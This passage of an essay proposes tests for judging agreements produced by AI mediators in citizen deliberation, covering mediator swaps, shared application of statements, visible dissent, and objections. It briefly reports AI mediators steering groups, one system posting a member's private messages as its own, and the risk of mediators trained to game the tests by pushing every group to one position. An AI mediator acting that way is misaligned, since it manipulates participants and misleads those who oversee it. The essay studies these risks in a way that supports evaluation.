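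For example, Parisi and colleagues could have told participants that people with the questioning facilitator gave less to a women's charity than people without one. Some might have replied that the discussion had convinced them another charity was more urgent, and others might have asked to divide the money differently. The agreement passes the test if people who know how they were influenced mostly keep their new views, including those who moved furthest.

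An ordinary satisfaction survey can't replace these questions, since the participants preferred having facilitators, even though the facilitators steered them. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) also warns that users may prefer validation to challenge and agreement to productive disagreement.

Disclosure can prompt misleading approval or misleading objections. Participants may approve of the process because their standards changed during it, so their earlier answers matter. Organisers could also ask people who never took part. Tessler and colleagues note that people sometimes distrust a result because an algorithm produced it, even when the result is better. Groups with human mediators should therefore receive an equally full account, so that organisers can distinguish objections to the influence from objections to machines. Organisers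 can disclose only the influence they have found, so they should compare mediators first.

### 6. People apply the statement alike

Everyone in a group might approve the statement "The state should encourage voting without punishing anyone" and still disagree about which policies it allows. One test is to have each participant decide separately whether it allows particular policies, such as a tax rebate for voters, a small cut in benefits for non-voters or a public list of people who didn't vote. If a group of five splits three to two on a policy, only four of the ten pairs of participants agree, fewer than the five expected if each person had tossed a coin.

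A group could easily endorse inclusive public squares without agreeing on which squares are inclusive. In *The urban right to AI* (2026), people agreed fairly well when they ranked images by some visual qualities, but agreement was near zero or negative for "inclusive" and "practical". In a second experiment, 12 people rated 20 images on four criteria. Group discussion increased their agreement on all four, but agreement remained lower for inclusiveness than for aesthetics.

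Participants should judge the cases before they compare answers, because discussion raises agreement on cases. Somebody other than the mediator should choose the cases. Some should be hard, since five people with very different values may all agree on an easy one, such as whether the statement rules out prison for non-voters. The cases should also state the relevant facts, so that participants don't disagree merely because they imagine different consequences. This test adapts a proposal by researchers working with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders to select concrete statements as well as popular ones.

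### 7. Dissent and separate reasons stay visible

The published result should include how many people still disagree, how strongly, and why. It should also list the separate reasons for the majority's view and where each came from, so that 50 judgements based on one article don't look independent. Dissenters should confirm that the account of their position is accurate. A report that mentions only "broad support" fails this test. In their work on meta-consensus, Dryzek and Niemeyer explain why disagreements are worth recording, and Zaghouani would require every draft to include a line naming unresolved conflicts of value.

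Software can help find omissions. In Zaghouani's hypothetical consultation on transport, 12 of 200 participants want vehicles that wheelchair users can board, but the draft mentions only "inclusive design". The similarity score between the draft and their contributions is 0.52, below a suggested warning level of 0.7. But a draft can score well by using dissenters' vocabulary without conveying their point, so Zaghouani recommends human judges for questions of fair representation.

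Groups can also report dissent without having considered it. In the study of groups with a senior member, one AI system paraphrased the minority member's private messages and posted them as its own. The minority member participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied. The majority discounted the messages because they seemed to come from a machine.

### When the results conflict

Flechtner's principle that a group must meet every necessary condition applies here too, so success on one test can't make up for clear failure on another that is necessary. The tests are not all necessary for every claim:

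| Test | Role |
|---|---|
| Separate groups agree | Necessary for claims about a whole population; otherwise adds evidence |
| Result survives a new mediator | Necessary |
| Views follow reasons | Necessary |
| View holds in private, over time and under challenge | Privacy and challenge are necessary; duration adds evidence |
| Participants accept the process and the change | Necessary |
| People apply the statement alike | Necessary if the result is a written statement |
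| Dissent and reasons stay visible | Necessary, because outsiders can't check the agreement without them |

How long an agreement lasts is only supporting evidence, because people may drop a sound view when they return to one-sided news or keep an unsound one out of pride. Acceptance is necessary because extrapolation is supposed to follow standards that people accept. Opinion mixing, a higher Deliberative Reason Index and satisfied participants are also supporting evidence, but no agreement should pass or fail because of them.

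When an agreement fails a necessary test, organisers can often make a narrower claim that passes. Suppose that in case C the average rating started at 3 and ended at 5 with one mediator and 7 with the other. The size of the change depends on the mediator, but support rose with both, so organisers could report that it rose without saying by how much. If the averages had ended at 2 and 4, the direction would also depend on the mediator, and organisers couldn't claim even a rise. Similarly, if people approve a statement but apply it differently, organisers can report the cases on which people agree instead of the statement.

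A narrow failure may be a false alarm. If seven independent tests each had a 5% chance of wrongly failing a sound agreement, the agreement would fail at least one about 30% of the time (1 − 0.95⁷). Organisers should therefore repeat any test that an agreement only just fails, under rules set in advance, so that they aren't tempted to repeat only the tests whose results they dislike.

### Objections

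Some human deliberation would certainly fail these tests too, since which table people sat at affected their views on the federal budget, and mock juries drifted towards higher awards. That is a reason to claim less for human agreements as well, but it doesn't excuse AI mediators. An AI mediator that fails the tests could still be the better choice for a town meeting if the human alternative does worse.

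A widely used AI mediator can be less biased than a typical human mediator and still distort the combined result of many deliberations far more. Suppose 1,000 human mediators each push their group in a random direction, typically by about 1 point. When an official averages the results, the errors mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.03 points (1/√1000). If one AI system instead pushes all 1,000 groups half a point in the same direction, the error is 0.5 points. The errors of human mediators who share a profession and a culture would cancel less completely, but the mediators would have to be very alike to produce an error as large as the AI's.

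In practice, developers could train their systems to pass these tests. A mediator rewarded for low variance between groups could learn to push every group to the same position. Hewitt and colleagues say that developers shouldn't use their benchmark as a training target, and Zaghouani warns that operators could manipulate measures of diversity to simulate inclusion. Using several tests makes this harder, because a mediator that pushes every group to one position would pass the test of separate groups but fail the test that replaces it with human mediators. Independent auditors could also choose the cases, corrections and counterarguments, and keep them secret until the discussion is over. These precautions would become less effective if people learned to mediate by copying AI, because the human mediators would then share the AI's habits.

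The test of separate groups may also be unfair to communities whose histories give them different reasons. Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, ran three standardised citizens' juries in Scotland on the principles for deciding about wind farms. The juries met in three places: one with a wind farm, one with a planned wind farm, and one with neither. They surveyed jurors at the start and after the jurors had received information, reflected and deliberated. Information consistently had the most influence, but the size and direction of the changes depended on who was on the jury and where it met.

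People who live beside turbines may know things that others don't, and a village where a developer has broken a promise has a reason for distrust that another village lacks. Juries in different places could therefore reach different conclusions that are all sound. But Thompson and colleagues had only one jury in each place, so they couldn't fully separate the effect of the place from the luck of who served. Several juries in each place would help. If juries in the same place agree, juries in different places differ, and the difference persists after they have read one another's reasons, it is fair to treat each conclusion as sound for its own community, but not as what Scotland as a whole would value.

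Finally, people may not converge at all, which is a legitimate result. Niemeyer and colleagues aim for meta-consensus rather than agreement on what to do. Even in Northern Ireland, people might accept that the other side's British or Irish identity rests on good reasons without coming to share it. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) includes audit questions on whether organisers foresaw disagreement as well as agreement, and whether participants regard either outcome as legitimate.

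Most of the tests also apply to lasting disagreement. Ana may support fines and Ben oppose them, and each may hold that view whichever mediator is used, in response to reasons, months later, and with full knowledge of how they came to it. In that case, deliberation would have extrapolated both people's values without producing a common answer. A government that needs a decision on fines can hold a vote or negotiate a compromise, but it shouldn't describe the outcome as something everyone would come to value.
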